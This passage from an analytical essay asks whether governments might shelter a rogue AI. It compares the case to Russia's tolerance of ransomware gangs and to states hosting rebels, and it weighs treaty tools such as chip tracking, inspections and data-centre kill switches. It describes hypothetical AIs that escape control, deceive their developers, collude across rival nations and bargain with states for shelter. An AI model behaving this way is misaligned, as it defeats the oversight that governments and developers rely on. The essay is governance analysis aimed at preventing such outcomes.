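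The scenario also shows how a state might shelter a rogue AI built at home, with no foreign power or secret deal involved. Researchers at the leading American company warn that its best model may be working against them. A committee of company and government representatives hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese are two months behind, and votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

AI 2027 aims at predictive accuracy but presents itself as one of many possible futures. These stories are not evidence that such things will happen, and they do not come from independent observers. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion, Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo helped to shape the 2026 scenario. Several people find shelter plausible, which is a reason to examine the idea, but their agreement adds little evidence because they often talk to each other.

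*AI 2027 Response* finds the collusion between the American and Chinese systems implausible because one is so much more powerful than the other and the negotiations would be so difficult. Neither AI could enforce the other's promises, which is the same problem that makes a bargain with a government risky. In AI 2027 they solve it by building Consensus-1 together, which works only if each can check what the other puts into it. Kokotajlo himself wrote that the 2026 scenario, which also ends with a treaty negotiated by AIs, felt a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

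### What criminals and rebels suggest

We have better evidence on how states treat dangerous humans who mainly harm their rivals. Russia, for example, has tolerated ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that about 74% of ransomware revenue in 2021, or more than $400 million, went to gangs probably connected with Russia. Many of these gangs' programs would not run on computers set to Russian. In May 2021 one gang's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the American east coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the criminals.

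A state that tolerates criminals sometimes gets their help in return. According to an American indictment from 2017, Russian intelligence officers worked with a hacker who was already wanted in the United States, instead of arresting him. He helped them break into Yahoo, which exposed at least 500 million accounts, and used his access to make money for himself.

Russia could act against the gangs when it wanted to. In January 2022 its security service arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil gang and said the Americans had asked it to. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. The relationship between the two governments had changed far more than the gangs had, which is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on a rival's goodwill to remove a rogue AI.

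Criminals of this sort do not threaten to overthrow the Kremlin. Armed rebels are a harder test, because they can become dangerous to their hosts. In *Rebels without Borders* (2009), the political scientist Idean Salehyan found that about 55% of rebel groups active since 1945 had used territory outside the country whose government they were fighting. Their hosts tended to be either too weak to evict them or hostile to that government. Foreign bases made civil wars last longer and made conflict more likely between the host and the state the rebels were fighting.

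These findings support the idea that rivalry creates shelter, but the 55% is a share of rebel groups, so it does not mean that most governments would offer shelter. However, a rogue AI, like a rebel group, needs only one host. If it approached 30 governments and each independently had a 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 79%.

States that sheltered armed groups have often regretted it. Palestinian armed groups in Jordan became so powerful that King Hussein sent his army against them in 1970, and he had expelled them by the following summer. Many moved to Lebanon, which Israel invaded in 1982. In Zaire, Hutu forces responsible for the Rwandan genocide regrouped in refugee camps near the border. Rwanda invaded in 1996 with Zairean allies, and the government that had let the Hutu forces stay fell within a year. So governments sometimes shelter groups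 that could destroy them or provoke an invasion, because they misjudge the danger or cannot do anything about it.

Salehyan and two colleagues later found that foreign governments were most likely to support rebels of moderate strength. Weak groups make poor allies, and strong ones need less help. If the same is true of AI, the risk of a state making a bargain with a rogue AI is highest when the AI is capable enough to be useful but still looks containable.

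The comparison is imperfect. King Hussein knew roughly how many fighters he faced and could drive them over a border, whereas a government that expelled a rogue AI could not be sure it had found every copy. Rebels also usually want to govern a country other than their host's, but a rogue AI's goals may conflict with every government's. This should make states more reluctant to shelter one, if they understand the danger. Russia, for example, might have treated the gangs very differently if they had been able to take over Moscow's power stations.

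### Duties to search and remove

International law already contains something like a duty to refuse shelter. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to deny safe haven to people who finance, plan or commit terrorist acts, but governments have argued ever since about who counts as a terrorist. A similar rule for rogue AI would need an agreed definition. It would also have to require governments to search for rogue AIs as well as remove any they find, because otherwise a government could avoid the duty by not looking.

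The most detailed model is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Aaron Scher, who criticised Barak's original argument, co-wrote it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and monitor AI chips. The treaty is meant to stop people from building a dangerous AI, but many of the same measures would also help in hunting for one that has escaped.

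The coalition would locate chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", which one country can demand in another. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to operate at a monitored site. This would make it much harder for a government to secretly host a rogue AI on a large scale. The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

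*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start locating chips immediately if governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. In future, timing a chip's responses to signals from servers around the world might prove where it is, but only if engineers can stop owners from extracting the secret key that identifies each chip. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find hidden data centres.

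Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Much of this research concerns large training runs, whereas a sheltered AI may mostly need chips to run on. Inspectors might confirm that every chip was in its declared place and that nobody was training a new model, and still not know whether a rogue AI was running in the building. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model important but difficult, and most of the methods they describe need years of development.

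Whistleblowers and interviews are available now and could expose a bargain between a government and a rogue AI, because officials, engineers and guards would be involved and any of them might talk. They can't expose an AI that none of the staff has noticed. If a government wrongly believes it controls the AI, its staff would sincerely tell inspectors that all was well. Foreign specialists who tested the model with their own tools might then help the government more than its own experts, who could be relying on the AI's advice.

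If a government expects sanctions whenever a rogue AI is found on its territory, officials who discover one will be tempted to keep quiet, and the state will end up tolerating an AI it had sheltered unknowingly. A better rule would treat a prompt report as compliance, provide help with the removal, and penalise only governments that hid the AI or refused to act.

### States outside the agreement

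If the two largest powers reached an agreement, a rogue AI could still go elsewhere. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence. They estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They expect the two countries to attract nearly every other state with security guarantees and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and to sanction reluctant ones. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects.

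The 2026 scenario similarly combines threats and rewards. The United States promises to expel the diplomats of any country that harbours the rogue AI and to restrict its trade. It also sets aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and opens its own centres to foreign inspectors. On the shares used earlier, that would be about 11 percentage points, slightly more than China's share. This compute would compete directly with the rogue AI's offer. In the scenario, more than a dozen countries still turn down the American offer because borrowed compute would leave them dependent on the United States.

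A coalition that included both the United States and China could put far more pressure on a weak state than either could alone, because the state could not turn to one for protection from the other. The coalition would have much less power over those two countries themselves. If one of them were sheltering the AI, the other would again have to choose between persuasion and an attack on a nuclear power.

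Kokotajlo has proposed a way to make that choice less dangerous. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which each country would give its rival a kill switch for any data centre built after the agreement, or would build the data centre in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's site without starting a world war. Either country could then shut down or destroy a data centre where the other was protecting a rogue AI. But each would have to trust its rival not to press the switch during a trade dispute, and both would have to keep the switches away from the rogue AI, which could use them to shut down data centres needed for the defence.

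The same plan assumes that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. If so, about one point would remain undeclared, as much as the rogue AI had in the first of the earlier tables.
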